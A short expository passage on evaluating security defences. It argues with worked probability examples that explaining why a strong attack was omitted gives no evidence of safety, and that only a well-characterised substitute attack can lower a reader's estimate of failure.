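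Even a perfect reason for leaving out an attack is no evidence that the defence is safe. In the example about whether the attack was affordable, the reader started with a 50% estimate that the defence would fail and stayed there. If similar defences have mostly failed and the reader starts at 80%, a good reason leaves the estimate at 80%.

Only a test can lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the missing attack would break the defence. Suppose a substitute attack succeeds against 80% of the defences that the missing attack would break, and never against the others. If the substitute fails against the paper's defence, a reader who started at 50% can go down to about 17%. If the substitute succeeds against only 20% of the defences that the missing attack would break, its failure lowers the estimate only to about 44%. A group without the budget for the strongest attack therefore does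 better to spend its money on a good substitute, and to show how often that substitute succeeds where the strongest attack does, than to write another page explaining why the attack was too expensive.
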